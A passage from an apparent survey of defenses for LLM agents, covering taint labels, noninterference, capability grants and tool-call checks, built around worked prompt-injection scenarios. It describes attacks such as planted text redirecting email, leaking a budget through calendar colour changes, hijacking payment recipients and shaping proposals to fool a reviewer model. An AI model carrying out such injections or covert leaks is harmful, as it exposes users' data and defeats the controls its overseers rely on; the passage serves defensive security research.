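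If the source labels are correct and complete, the join of everything the model read is never too low for its output, whatever an attacker writes. Sightline's guarantee is weaker because it is an average over calls that resemble the calibration examples. The 1% figure doesn't cover text unlike those examples, which an attacker has every reason to send. Errors also persist, because once the kernel wrongly drops a label, every later join that relies on that output lacks it too. If misses were independent, an agent relying on fifty such decisions, each with a 1% chance of error, would have about a 40% chance of at least one error.

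Some researchers would put the uncertainty into the label. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, in which each label has a confidence score between 0 and 1 and passes to new data if the labeled data causally contributed to it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly suggests labels that measure how much information an output carries about each source. The kernel then needs a cutoff, because the lattice order doesn't determine whether a summary with a 30% chance of containing budget figures may go to Carla. A cutoff may be good enough for a casual message, but the join is safer where one leak would do serious harm.

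### Memory that outlasts a request

An agent that keeps data between requests can lose track of where the data came from. Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. If the agent stored the details without their label, the attacker's number now looks like data the agent already had.

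The SPA system stores each result in separate parts: the value, its label, and a description of its format, its purpose and the request that produced it. For each new request, a planning model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The model sees the descriptions of stored results but never their values. The kernel then checks the labels throughout the plan, including those of any condition that determines whether a step runs. A stored value keeps its original label when a plan retrieves it. If an account number was untrusted when it was stored, a later plan that passes it to a payment tool requiring trusted input fails the check. SPA then ends the request instead of asking for a new plan, because an attacker could use repeated feedback to influence the planner.

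Keeping a label on each stored item also limits label creep. A request on Tuesday starts with a fresh label and takes on only the restrictions of the items it retrieves, not those of everything the agent read on Monday.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA by splitting 97 AgentDojo tasks into sequences of two to five requests. When a later request needed an item that an earlier one had stored, the later plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them, so descriptions alone are usually enough to find the right item. With no attack under way, the checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because ordinary work often passes outside data to sensitive tools.

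Storing labels reduced the attack success rate only from 0.3% to 0.2%, because planning before reading had already stopped almost all attacks. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack was a weak test of stored data, since it succeeded only 0.6% of the time even when the planner could read stored values directly and nothing checked labels. The invoice example is therefore a better argument for storing labels than these figures are.

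Gregory and colleagues simulated the opposite arrangement, in which each agent has a lasting memory with a single label that can only rise. They generated random tasks of 20 tool calls, divided them among five agents and marked some calls as sensitive. They used no language model and measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label, which is only a rough proxy for lost usefulness. The baseline was an ideal layout in which agents exchange data directly and only when the task requires it. With four sensitive calls, passing all messages through a central coordinator raised the share by about 5 percentage points over this baseline, and arranging the agents in a ring raised it by about 3. Both increases occur because agents that only forward a message still pick up its label.

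Dividing the same work among more agents lowered the share, and so did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But adding agents creates more connections to monitor, and the number of connections can grow quadratically with the number of agents. Kravchenko and colleagues separate work in a similar way within a single agent, giving each branch its own label. Gregory and colleagues found that even in the ideal layout, some calls ran under labels that their agents had picked up earlier. They conclude that a good layout has to be combined with a way to deliberately relax labels.

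## What label tracking can and cannot prove

Even if every source has the right label, every join is correct and every check runs, Carla may still learn something about the budget by watching what Ana's agent does. How much she can learn depends on whether the system has noninterference or only explicit secrecy, a weaker property. Noninterference prevents a secret from having any effect on what she sees, while explicit secrecy only prevents secret data from being copied to places she can see.

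### Two properties and a program that separates them

Call two starting states alike, written d₁ ≈ d₂, if they agree on everything Carla may read. They may contain different budgets. The two properties then make these demands of every such pair:

- **Noninterference:** run(d₁) ≈ run(d₂), where run(d) is the state the agent leaves behind when it starts from d.
- **Explicit secrecy:** g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂), where g is the series of data operations the agent performed when it started from d₁, up to any point in the run.

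The second definition, explicit secrecy, replays the same operations on different data, regardless of whether the agent would still have chosen them. It is newer than noninterference, which goes back to a 1982 paper by Goguen and Meseguer. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues proposed it in *Explicit Secrecy* to state what taint tracking guarantees, which researchers had largely not studied even though many taint trackers were in use.

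To see the difference, suppose that Ana's agent can also change a shared calendar, which Carla reads, and that it runs this program:

```
overspent = read_file("budget").overspent
if overspent:
    cancel_event(review)
else:
    confirm_event(review)
```

The program copies nothing from the budget into the calendar. If the budget is overspent, the operations are "read the budget, then mark the review as cancelled". Replaying them on a healthy budget also marks the review as cancelled, so Carla sees the same calendar. The same reasoning applies to the other branch, so the program satisfies explicit secrecy. It violates noninterference, because the two budgets lead to different calendars and Carla can work out which one Ana has. This is an implicit flow, in which a secret affects which operations the program runs but not the data it copies. A program that wrote the remaining balance into the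 event's title would violate both properties.

Noninterference also applies to trust. If two runs start with all the same trusted data, they must end with the same trusted data, whatever an attacker put in the untrusted data.

### Why FIDES stops at explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues claim explicit secrecy for FIDES, but not the stronger property of noninterference. They argue that to enforce noninterference, the kernel would more or less have to forbid every call that outsiders can observe once any earlier call might have read a secret. If the agent reads the budget and then confirms a lunch with Carla, the kernel cannot determine whether a different budget would have led to a different call, because it has access to only one run. It would therefore have to block the agent from using the shared calendar for the rest of the run once the agent had read the budget.

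Schoepe and colleagues proved that the core algorithms of several popular taint trackers for ordinary software satisfy explicit secrecy. Costa and colleagues point to its use in web browsers and in TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for phones.

Whether FIDES would catch the calendar program depends on where the event's name comes from. If the model types the name itself after reading the budget, the name gets the context label and the secrecy rule blocks the call. If the name comes from a hidden variable whose label lets everyone read it, the name keeps that label and the call goes through, because the secrecy rule checks the label of the information sent, not the label of the decision to send it.

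### A calculus with model calls in it

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, set out to prove the stronger property. A lambda calculus is a minimal programming language built from functions, which researchers use to prove facts about programs in general. Theirs adds labels and a few operations on conversations. A model call works like this:

1. `send` turns a value into text and appends it to the conversation, whose label becomes the join of its old label and the value's.
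2. `recv` draws a response at random, with the probabilities that the model gives, and appends it too.
3. The interpreter parses the response as a piece of program and runs it.

The calculus tracks implicit flows with a program-counter label, which is the join of the labels of all data that influenced which instruction runs now. Everything an instruction produces gets at least this label. In the calendar program, both branches run under the budget's label, so even a public event name has that label when it is passed to the call, and a check in the calendar tool can block the call. In step 3, the program-counter label is the label of the whole conversation, so code that a model writes after reading Ben's notes cannot produce anything with a lower label than the notes, whatever the code contains.

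A program can also leak a secret through a branch it doesn't take. In an example from Garby and colleagues, a program tells the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model to set x to true. Either way, it then asks for x. Raising the conversation's label inside the secret branch would protect only the runs that enter it. In the other runs the conversation would stay public, and an answer of "false" would reveal that the secret is false. The interpreter therefore stops any run that tries to write to a public conversation from inside a secret branch. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter lacks an equivalent check, so a program can repeat this kind of leak any number of times.

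The main theorem holds for every program in the calculus, and its proof has been checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. It establishes termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, which means that a secret may affect whether a run finishes but nothing else. Because a model's responses are random, the theorem is stated in terms of probabilities. Each of two budgets gives a list of probabilities, one for every outcome that Carla can see. The theorem guarantees that there is a third list, with a total of at most 1, in which the number for each outcome is at least as high as in both of the other lists.

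If all runs finish, each list already adds up to 1, so the two must be identical. If some runs stop early, the lists can differ. Suppose the calendar showed "cancelled" in 60% of runs with one budget and "confirmed" in 60% with the other, and the remaining runs stopped. The third list would need a total of at least 1.2, so the theorem rules this out. At 50% each the total would be exactly 1, and the theorem would allow it, even though any run that finished would give the secret away. Garby and colleagues also prove a bound:

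distance between the lists ≤ (p₁ + p₂) / 2

Here the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that a run does not finish. The guarantee is strong only when runs rarely fail to finish.

It also assumes that somebody has labelled the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools. The calculus treats all data sources as part of the program, whereas a real agent's tools reach systems outside it. The guarantee in *Language-Based Agent Control* similarly requires the whole application, including the code that retries failed steps, to be in the controlled language. A kernel with access only to calls and results has less basis for such a guarantee. *PACE* (2026), a defense that works at that boundary, uses probabilistic noninterference as a standard for comparison but explicitly does not claim to achieve it.

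### How much can leak through control

Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and instructions are interchangeable, because an attacker can then leak data efficiently through control flow. The programmer decides which branches an ordinary program has, but any text an agent's model reads can become a new program. Suppose planted text tells the model to change the review's calendar color once for each digit of the budget total, using a different color for each of the ten possible digits. Six calls would reveal a six-digit total to anyone watching the calendar, though no call would contain any part of it.

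Costa and colleagues' definition has a related weakness, because it treats the conversation and the hidden variables as part of the program, not as data. If the model reads the total and types it into an email, the total appears in g as a fixed argument. Replaying g on another budget sends the old total again, so the copy does not count as a leak under the definition. FIDES's secrecy rule would still block the email to Carla because the argument has the context label, so in this case the labels protect more than the formal property requires.

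In practice, FIDES also has a trust rule. If every call that Carla can observe requires a trusted context, planted text cannot direct those calls, so the color scheme never starts. The agent can still give away information by doing its job, such as when it cancels a review because the money has run out. That leak may be acceptable in exchange for an agent that can keep working after it has read a secret. But this defense depends on how widely the trust rule applies. In FIDES's own tests, an agent with untrusted text in its context could still send messages that passed the secrecy check.

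Garby and colleagues offer some evidence that an agent can still be useful under full tracking. They wrote an agent in their calculus, called Randori, and ran it three times on each of 16 banking tasks. With label enforcement on and GPT-5.2 as the model, it completed 36 of the 48 runs. But it could endorse untrusted data, which means deliberately treating the data as more trusted. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, removing that option cut completed runs from 36 to 30. The difficulties they describe mostly concern making payments based on untrusted data, so the result is weaker evidence about secrecy, where Costa and colleagues expected noninterference to be too strict.

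*We are Family* (Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld) describes a range of methods between tracking data alone and tracking both data and control, with a trade-off between how much leaks and how much the system permits. NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent*, estimates implicit flows instead of forbidding them. Before a sensitive call, it replaces an untrusted source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still make the call. It raises an alert if the answer is no. The confidence attached to each alert is the judging model's own uncalibrated estimate, so NeuroTaint is a detector and doesn't prove anything. Because it replaces only one source at a time, it could also miss a call that either of two sources would have caused on its own.

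### A denial that gives something away

Suppose the agent opens the budget only if a private note from Ben says money is tight, and then tries to send Carla a routine reminder either way. If the agent has read the budget, the kernel denies the reminder. If Carla was expecting it, she can infer from its absence what the note said.

When a policy denies a tool call, the formal FIDES algorithm aborts the run, while the version that Costa and colleagues tested returns the denial to the model as a tool message so that the agent can try something else. Both responses can leak information, and explicit secrecy doesn't cover either leak because the denial only affects which operations take place.

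The LLMbda theorem does not cover what a run reveals by aborting, since a secret can determine whether the run finishes. One aborted run can reveal a bit, and if the system restarts the agent, each further run can reveal another. CaMeL's retry loop adds a further problem because it runs outside the interpreter that checks labels. Each attempt therefore starts with a clean label, even though it depends on error messages from the previous one. CaMeL censors those messages to limit the damage, but this provides no formal guarantee.

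A program in the calculus can avoid the abort by testing a label before it acts. The test checks whether some data may flow to label l, and its result is labelled l joined with the program-counter label. This is safe even if Carla can see everything at level l. Data hidden from her always fails the test, whatever its label, so the result reveals nothing about it. The theorem then covers the denial like any other result. This protection depends on whether the denial, and everything the agent does in response, stays inside the tracked program. Randori rehearses in an artificial world first, so the error messages that prompt its retries cannot depend on real data.

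### An injection that changes only the text

Ben's notes could contain an instruction for any model summarizing them to report that the project is on schedule. An isolated model would follow it, and the agent would mail the summary to Carla as Ana asked. The attack would change neither the tool nor the recipient.

Explicit secrecy does not apply here because no secret is involved. Noninterference for trust applies and holds, because untrusted notes may change only untrusted output and the summary is labeled untrusted. The false summary gets through because the policy accepts untrusted text in the body of a mail. A policy that required a trusted body would stop it, along with every accurate summary of Ben's notes. Costa and colleagues exclude such attacks from the scope of FIDES. They suggest that the interface could show the label to the reader, which would at least warn Carla.

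The same limit applies when the text is an instruction to pay. Two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, both in a task where the user asks the agent to read a file and pay as it instructs. The attacker replaced the file's contents, and the agent's plan endorsed whatever the file contained. Without that endorsement, the labels block both the fraudulent payment and the genuine one. Garby and colleagues report that similar cases remained in four separately built systems, and conclude that labels cannot show whether an instruction in a document is genuine.

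### An honest model that misreads its user

Ana asks the agent to clear last month's events from her calendar. She wants them archived, but the agent deletes them. Only her request influenced the call. Both properties compare starting states that differ in secret or untrusted data, and no such data plays a part here, so both hold even though the agent did not do what she wanted.

The LLMbda theorem doesn't assume that the model answers well, so for plans that endorse nothing, its guarantee holds even if an attacker fully controls the model. For the same reason, the theorem cannot show that a call is the one the user wanted.

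A strict secrecy rule does limit the harm from such mistakes, because it blocks any email of budget figures to Carla, whatever the reason for it. FIDES's tests use a more lenient rule for `send_email`. The kernel allows an email that would break secrecy if the decision to send it came from a trusted context, on the assumption that the user intended it. If the agent had read only the budget, which is trusted, and wrongly concluded that Ana wanted its figures sent to Carla, this rule would allow the email. The rule therefore relies on the model interpreting the user correctly, although Costa and colleagues warn that models misinterpret users even when all the data is trustworthy.

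Proofs about exceptions have the same gap. Kravchenko and colleagues prove limits on calls that need special permission, but a mistaken call that already satisfies the policy doesn't need it, so those limits don't apply. The system would have needed a record of what Ana had authorized to stop the deletion.

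## Capabilities: authority carried by a grant

A capability is an unforgeable grant of certain actions on a named resource, and it can record what Ana authorized. The idea dates from the mid-1960s, when designers were building computers that ran several people's programs at once. Each running computation had a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to one object, such as a block of memory, and recorded what the computation could do with it, such as read it but not write to it. Some entries also marked the object as owned, which let the computation delete it or give others access. A program used a capability by giving its position in the list. The supervisor, the trusted core of the system, maintained the list, so a program could refer only to entries it already had and could not gain access by guessing a name.

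An access-control list, by contrast, is attached to an object and names who may use it. When a program requests a file by name, the operating system identifies the requester and looks for it in the file's list. Capabilities and access-control lists can record the same permissions. They differ when one program acts for several parties, because the access-control check identifies the requester but not the party whose authority is meant to apply to the request.

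### The confused deputy

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, published in 1988, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The staff wanted the compiler to record which language features people used, in a SYSX file called STAT. They gave it a license to write to files in its home directory.
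3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL.
4. A user ran the compiler and named BILL as the file for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The license covered the request, so the operating system agreed, and the output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler is the confused deputy. It had one authority from the user and another from its license, and it could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. Access-control lists would not have helped. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* retells the case with such lists. Ordinary users may not write to the billing file but the compiler may, so the compiler's write passes the check.

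Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory. It could check for the file BILL by name and refuse to write to it, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever SYSX gained another sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two, and files were not the only resource to protect.

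In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would give it another for the output file. The user would have no capability for BILL to give. A capability both identifies the file and permits the write, whereas at Tymshare the user supplied the name and the permission came from the license. GNU's *confused deputy* describes the problem as a possible consequence of separating designation from authorization in this way.

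An agent that logs in to Ana's mail server with her full credentials is in the compiler's position:

| At Tymshare | In Ana's mailbox |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The agent |
| The license to write in SYSX | Ana's credentials, which cover her whole mailbox |
| The file name that the user typed | An address that an attacker planted in Ben's notes |
| The operating system checks the compiler's license | The mail server checks Ana's credentials |
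| The compiler overwrites the billing records | The agent mails the project summary to a stranger |

Ana's case is harder in one respect, because planted text can lead the model to pick the wrong authority. Hardy's compiler worked as its programmers intended and would have used the right authority each time if the system had let it. If Ana's agent held one grant to mail Carla and another to mail anyone, a line in the notes could lead it to use the broader one. Capabilities therefore protect Ana only if each is narrow and the agent has no credentials that work without them.

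### Two meanings of the word

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) point out in *ToolFence* that papers on agents use "capability" in two senses. In their system it means a grant to make a certain kind of call, while in CaMeL it means the tag that records a value's source and permitted readers, which is similar to a taint label. Here "capability" always means the grant.

### What a grant contains

A grant for a tool call identifies its holder, the tool, the operation and the resource. It also limits the arguments, the number of uses and the time in which the holder may use it. The arguments need the most care, because an attacker who can't make the agent call a new tool may still change the recipient of a call that Ana wanted. Li and colleagues call this within-tool hijacking. ToolFence gives each argument one of three bindings:

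- **Fixed.** The value must equal one that the kernel took from the user's request, or from a trusted record, before the agent started work.
- **Derived.** The value must appear in a named field of the output of a named tool, and that tool must have run in the current session. If it hasn't, the call fails.
- **Free.** The model may choose any value.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. The amount is fixed, and the recipient is derived from the bill's recipient field. An account number from another message fails the check, even if the tool and the amount are right. But a derived argument is only as reliable as its source, so an attacker who can edit the bill can still choose the recipient.

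In the same terms, the grant for "mail Carla once" might look like this:

```
grant mail_carla_once {
  holder:       Ana's assistant, this session
  tool:         send_email
  operation:    send
  resource:     Ana's outgoing mail
  to:           fixed (Carla's address in Ana's contacts)
  cc, bcc:      fixed (empty)
  attachments:  fixed (empty)
  subject:      free
  body:         free
  budget:       1 use
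  expires:      10 minutes after issue
}
```

Ana typed a name, not an address, so the kernel has to look up the address. It should use a contact list that incoming mail cannot change, or an attacker could plant a false address for Carla. The grant also keeps the copy fields empty, because with an unrestricted `bcc` an attacker could use planted text to add a stranger to an email that otherwise matched the grant.

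The grant gives these answers for the calls that Ana's agent might propose:

| Proposed call | Does the grant cover it? |
|---|---|
| Summary of the notes to Carla | yes |
| Summary written after reading the notes and the budget, to Carla | yes |
| The same summary to Ben | no, wrong recipient |
| Budget figures to Carla | yes |
| Summary to an address found only in the notes | no, wrong recipient |
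| A second mail to Carla | no, budget spent |

The grant allows the body to include the budget figures because the body is a free argument. The body cannot be a derived argument, since a summary is new text that appears in no tool's output. If the agent also needs a grant to read, and the kernel issues one only for Ben's notes, the agent cannot read the budget. If reads are not restricted this way, the kernel has to check the labels as well as the grant.

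When a grant has a budget of one use, ToolFence reserves that use before the call runs, in the same step as the check, so two simultaneous calls cannot both pass. It marks the use as consumed if the call succeeds and restores it if the call verifiably did not run. If the mail server times out and it is unclear whether the email was sent, the use stays reserved, so the agent cannot send a second copy.

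Li and colleagues removed the argument bindings to measure their effect. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, on a benchmark that mixed injected tool output with poisoned memory, attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time with no defense and 5.1% with the full system. Removing the bindings from the full system raised the rate to 24.0% but hardly changed the share of tasks completed under attack. In another test of 285 unauthorized calls, checking the tool stopped 31, checking the source of the arguments stopped another 23, and checking the stage of the task and the budget stopped 113 each. The researchers added the wrong-stage and repeated calls to the test themselves, so these counts show that the checks catch different violations but don't measure how common each violation is.

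### Conditions for issuing a grant

ToolFence draws up grants for a whole task. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that issues one for each call. The agent proposes a call and declares a purpose for it. A policy engine, a program that evaluates written rules, then issues a signed token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

- The tool is in the policy's catalog.
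- The policy lists the declared purpose, or intent, for that tool.
- The agent already holds valid tokens for every prerequisite, in the same session.
- The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already holds.
- No protected argument has support from untrusted content alone.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The system has not placed the agent in a sandbox after earlier suspicious behavior.

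The signature makes the token unforgeable, even though the agent holds it. Just before the tool runs, a separate gateway verifies the signature and checks that the token has not expired or been revoked, that enough budget remains, and that this agent may use the token for this action and resource.

The paper's sample grant for `send_money` accepts two purposes, paying a bill and sending a payment. It requires a token for checking the balance, marks the recipient as a protected argument, and limits the `send_money` token to one use within 30 seconds. The declared purpose is weak evidence by itself because the model supplies it, and an attacker who influences the model can make it declare that it is paying a bill. The provenance check is stronger. AgentCap records which values each source supplied and rejects a protected argument if only untrusted sources contained it, so a recipient that appears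 in both the user's request and an email still passes.

Forbidding certain combinations of capabilities can stop leaks that can't be detected from any single call, such as reading customer records and then writing to an outside address. It can also block legitimate tasks. For example, a rule against holding both mailbox access and permission to send mail would protect Ana's mailbox but make her request impossible.

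Trust scores can also penalize honest mistakes. An agent starts at 0.8 by default, and every denial multiplies its score by 0.7. One denial lowers a new agent's score to 0.56, below the 0.8 that the sample payment grant requires. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the remaining gap between the score and 1, so the agent would need 79 of them before it could pay again. Three denials in a row put an agent in the sandbox, so an attacker who can provoke denials might be able to disable it.

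None of the seven conditions for obtaining a token depends on how many tokens the agent has already used up. A budget of one limits each token, but an agent that meets the conditions again could obtain another. To enforce "mail Carla once", the kernel has to keep a count for the whole task, as ToolFence does.

### Passing a grant to another agent

Ana's assistant may hand part of its work to a second agent, for example one that writes and sends mail. It could lend that agent a grant, but only an equal or weaker one. Making a weaker capability from a stronger one is attenuation. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao define it by comparing each child grant with its parent:

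- action′ = action and resource′ = resource
- budget′ ≤ budget and expiry′ ≤ expiry
- depth′ < depth

Depth is the number of times the holder may still delegate. It must fall at every step, so every chain must end. Before accepting a call from the last agent in a chain, the gateway checks every signature, limit and revocation back to the token the policy engine issued.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTKERNEL*, a design for an operating system for agents, apply the rule to everything an agent may do. Let S(A) be the largest set of permissions that agent A can have. If A₀ delegates to A₁, A₁ to A₂ and so on, then:

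S(Aₙ) ⊆ S(Aₙ₋₁) ⊆ … ⊆ S(A₀)

Before creating each child agent, the kernel checks that the child's capabilities are a subset of those in the parent's signed credential, so no descendant can hold a capability that its ancestor lacks. The child's credential also expires no later than its parent's, and revoking the parent's credential revokes those of all its descendants. These guarantees assume that agents can reach tools only through the kernel. Zou and colleagues argue for the subset property from the design and leave machine-checked proofs to later work.

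The subset property limits each agent separately, which is not enough to enforce a budget. Suppose the assistant may send one email and lends that permission to two helpers. Each helper has a budget of one, no more than its parent's, yet together they could send two emails. ToolFence prevents this with a single budget that all the agents share.

Attenuation also allows a new confused deputy. In AgentCap, sending a message to another agent transfers no authority, and the system rejected all nine test attempts to escalate delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. But an agent without a grant can still message one that has it and request a tool call. If the grant holder makes the call, only the limits in the grant can stop it, because the call comes from an authorized agent.

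### Taking a grant back

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to add a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`. The agent needs the second file for only part of the job. If it keeps its temporary permission to change that file after it no longer needs it, a later injection could direct the agent to the file.

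His system, PORTICO, works from a written contract for the task, and a grant in it goes through these steps:

1. At first the agent can use only the API file, its test file and the command that runs the test.
2. The agent requests access to the serialization file. The contract allows this as an optional step, so PORTICO issues handles for reading and writing it. Each handle is an opaque reference that works only for this grant.
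3. The agent uses the handles to read and edit the file.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO revokes the grant before it considers the agent's next request.
5. If the agent tries an old handle, PORTICO rejects it before anything happens to the file.

The file's name may still be in the agent's context, but the agent can't access the file without a live handle. In this respect, PORTICO is closer to the capability lists of the 1960s than systems that take a name written by the model and then search for a matching grant.

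PORTICO uses only events from sources it trusts to decide when a grant closes, such as a test it launched itself or an approval from an authenticated person. An expiry time alone would leave the permission open if the work finished early, or close it too soon if the work ran long. The model can't close or extend a grant by writing that it has finished a subgoal, and it can't reopen a closed grant by asking again, because reopening requires a new trusted event.

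To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a copy that issued the same grants at the same times but never revoked them. The two behaved alike until the grants closed. After that, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse a grant, and the copy permitted all 10. In a separate test of six outdated writes, PORTICO executed none and the copy executed all of them. These results confirm that revocation works as designed, but they don't measure how often agents misuse old permissions in ordinary work.

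Revocation cannot undo an action, and it can come too late to stop one. If PORTICO has approved a write and the closing event arrives before the write takes effect, the write still goes through unless the system rechecks the handle immediately before writing. In the experiments, PORTICO avoided this by handling one request at a time.

### When the policy itself is wrong

Zou and colleagues contrast their subset property with policy engines such as OPA and Cedar, which they say "fail open" on misconfiguration. If someone writes too broad a rule, the engine grants the excess access and nothing else in the system detects the mistake, because the policy is the only authority. AgentCap is a useful test of this claim, because it is a policy engine that denies by default. Its response depends on the mistake:

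| Mistake in the policy | Result |
|---|---|
| No grant for a tool that the task needs | The engine denies the call |
| A prerequisite that conflicts with an exclusion rule | The agent can never obtain the token |
| A sensitive argument missing from the protected list | Any value passes |
| An untrusted field with no label | An attacker's value in that field can pass |
| A grant broader than the task needs | The excess calls pass |

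So AgentCap fails closed when a policy omits a permission, but fails open when it omits a restriction. Both kinds of error occurred. The system's analyzer found that a customer-service policy had made the `delete_customer` tool unusable. With GPT-4o running the agent, 5.09% of attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded, partly through arguments the policy had not protected and fields it had not labeled. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao call these policy gaps rather than enforcement failures, and acknowledge that the system cannot compensate for a policy that allows too much.

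The claim is therefore right about rules that are too broad, except that some of them can be detected. AgentCap's analyzer searches a policy before deployment for dangerous combinations, such as access to sensitive data together with a channel to the outside. It can find only the kinds of danger it was designed to detect, and it cannot determine which recipients Ana intended.

AgentKernel's protection has a similar limit. Under its subset property, each stage can only narrow what the previous stage allowed, so an operator's mistake cannot grant more than the developer allowed. But a first grant that is too broad stays too broad unless a later stage narrows it. The developer of a general mail assistant, for example, has to allow mail to anyone, so if the operator forgets to restrict the recipients, the assistant can send mail to anyone. PORTICO has the same limit. Santos-Grueiro found that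 a contract with too few permissions blocked legitimate work, and that the monitor enforced wrong permissions just as it enforced right ones.

### Who writes the grant

The kernel can derive a narrow grant from Ana's request "Mail a summary of Ben's notes to Carla" because it specifies the source, the action and the recipient. "Send Ben's notes to whoever needs them" doesn't specify a recipient, so someone or something has to decide what Ana meant, and the kernel's checks can be no better than that decision.

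In AgentCap, the developer writes the policy before any request arrives, so the policy can't name Carla. It can require that the recipient be supported by the user's request or some other trusted source. If Ana names nobody and the only addresses are in the notes, the call fails. PORTICO requires a contract for each task, which suits repeated engineering work better than a stream of casual requests.

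ToolFence has an isolated language model write the grants. The model reads only the user's request and reviewed descriptions of the tools, so text planted in an email cannot influence it. The kernel also replaces some of the model's proposed values, such as a tool's effect type, with values from a trusted record. The model may still misread Ana's request, and it often cannot foresee every step. When the agent proposes a call that no grant covers, a second isolated model reviews the proposal and may approve a new grant. If it does, the agent must propose the call again, and the kernel checks it against the new grant.

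The reviewer makes the system much more useful. Without it, in the Llama test above, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, less than with no defense at all, while attack success barely changed. But the reviewer judges proposals that an attacker may have shaped. Li and colleagues report that attackers who spread instructions over several records could make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the task, and that the reviewer sometimes approved permissions that were too broad. On a benchmark of such long attacks, attack success fell from 76.3% to 29.4% with Qwen3-max, a large improvement but far from a guarantee. ToolFence also reuses the form of an approved grant in later sessions, though not its values, so a bad approval could affect later tasks.

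For Ana's vague request, it is safest to grant only permission to read, let the agent suggest recipients, and ask her to confirm them. Her answer then fixes the recipient argument as if she had named the people at the start. This adds a step for her, and it works only if she can tell whether the suggested addresses are right.

A precise request can also be wrong. Five of the 285 unauthorized calls in ToolFence's test passed every check, all from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The kernel fixed the recipient from the request, as it was supposed to, so the payment matched the grant.

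## How the kernel decides a single call

Even when a grant allows one email to Carla, the kernel must check where a particular email's arguments came from and what data it would carry before letting it go out. The kernel must also ensure that the call it runs is the one it checked.

The kernel decides whether to allow a call just before the tool runs, when it has the actual arguments and the call has had no effect. Vetting tools in advance cannot replace this check. *PACE* gives the example of a mail add-on made up of code and written instructions for the model. The code always calls `send_email` with a body that the model supplies. The harmless version's instructions prescribe a fixed template, while the malicious version's tell the model to copy a credential from its context. A reviewer who examines only the code and the interface sees no difference between them. *PACE* proves that if a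 review reaches the same judgment on a safe version and a leaking one, no sound rule based on that judgment can exempt either from run-time checks. The result doesn't apply to reviews that can tell the two apart.

### The procedure

In outline, the kernel does this with each call the model proposes:

```
handle(proposal):
  call    = canonicalize(proposal)                      # 1
  grant   = find_grant(agent, call.tool, call.operation) # 2
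  labels  = trace_arguments_to_sources(call)            # 3
  out     = join(labels of the data the call sends,
                 label of the data the tool will read)  # 4
  checks  = [ grant covers the call and its sources,
              label policies hold for labels and out,   # 5
              history conditions hold ]                 # 6
  verdict = combine(checks)                             # 7
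  if verdict is not "allow": return verdict
  result  = execute(call), spending one use of grant    # 8
  label result; update context, log and grants          # 9
```

This is a composite, and published systems differ in which steps they include. Step 2 only finds a candidate grant. The kernel can't finish checking it until step 3, because a grant may require that a value came from a particular tool's output. Steps 1 to 7 change nothing outside the kernel, so the kernel has nothing to undo if it denies the call.

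### Putting the call in a standard form

Tools interpret the text the model writes, and different text can lead to the same action. For example, the paths `notes/../budget` and `budget` open the same file. The kernel therefore has to convert each argument to the form the tool will act on before it decides, or it could decide differently on two spellings of the same call.

Mailing lists need the same treatment. In one of Kravchenko and colleagues' test tasks for APPA, the user asks the agent to share a finance document with a steering committee's mailing list and then with the whole finance department's. The kernel must look up who is on each list before it can compare the recipients with the permitted readers.

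A call can have the right structure and still lack authorization. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CXI, a system that checks a call's authority just before the call runs. In the paper's 192 core test cases, a baseline that checked only structure let an unauthorized call through every time, because untrusted text could fill the sensitive fields. CXI let none through and admitted all legitimate calls. It also rejects any field that the tool's policy doesn't classify.

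Once the kernel has put a call's arguments into a standard form, it must keep them fixed. Otherwise, someone could edit an attachment after the kernel checks it but before it is sent. PACE stores each argument as a copy, or as a reference to one version of a file, and reads only this snapshot in later steps. If it can do neither, it refuses the call.

### Tracing each argument to its source

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, lists what the record of a tool call must contain: the tool, its schema, the argument values, the result, and whatever later used the result. With such a record, the kernel can look for the source of a new argument among earlier values.

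*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) gives a procedure for this search, used in a system called PACT. It tries these rules in order:

1. If the value exactly matches something the user entered or a trusted constant, it gets that source's label.
2. If it exactly matches a field or an object identifier in an earlier tool result, it gets the label of that field or object.
3. If it is clearly a transformation of known sources, it gets their combined label.
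4. If its source is unclear and the argument carries authority, as a recipient does, it gets a low-trust label.
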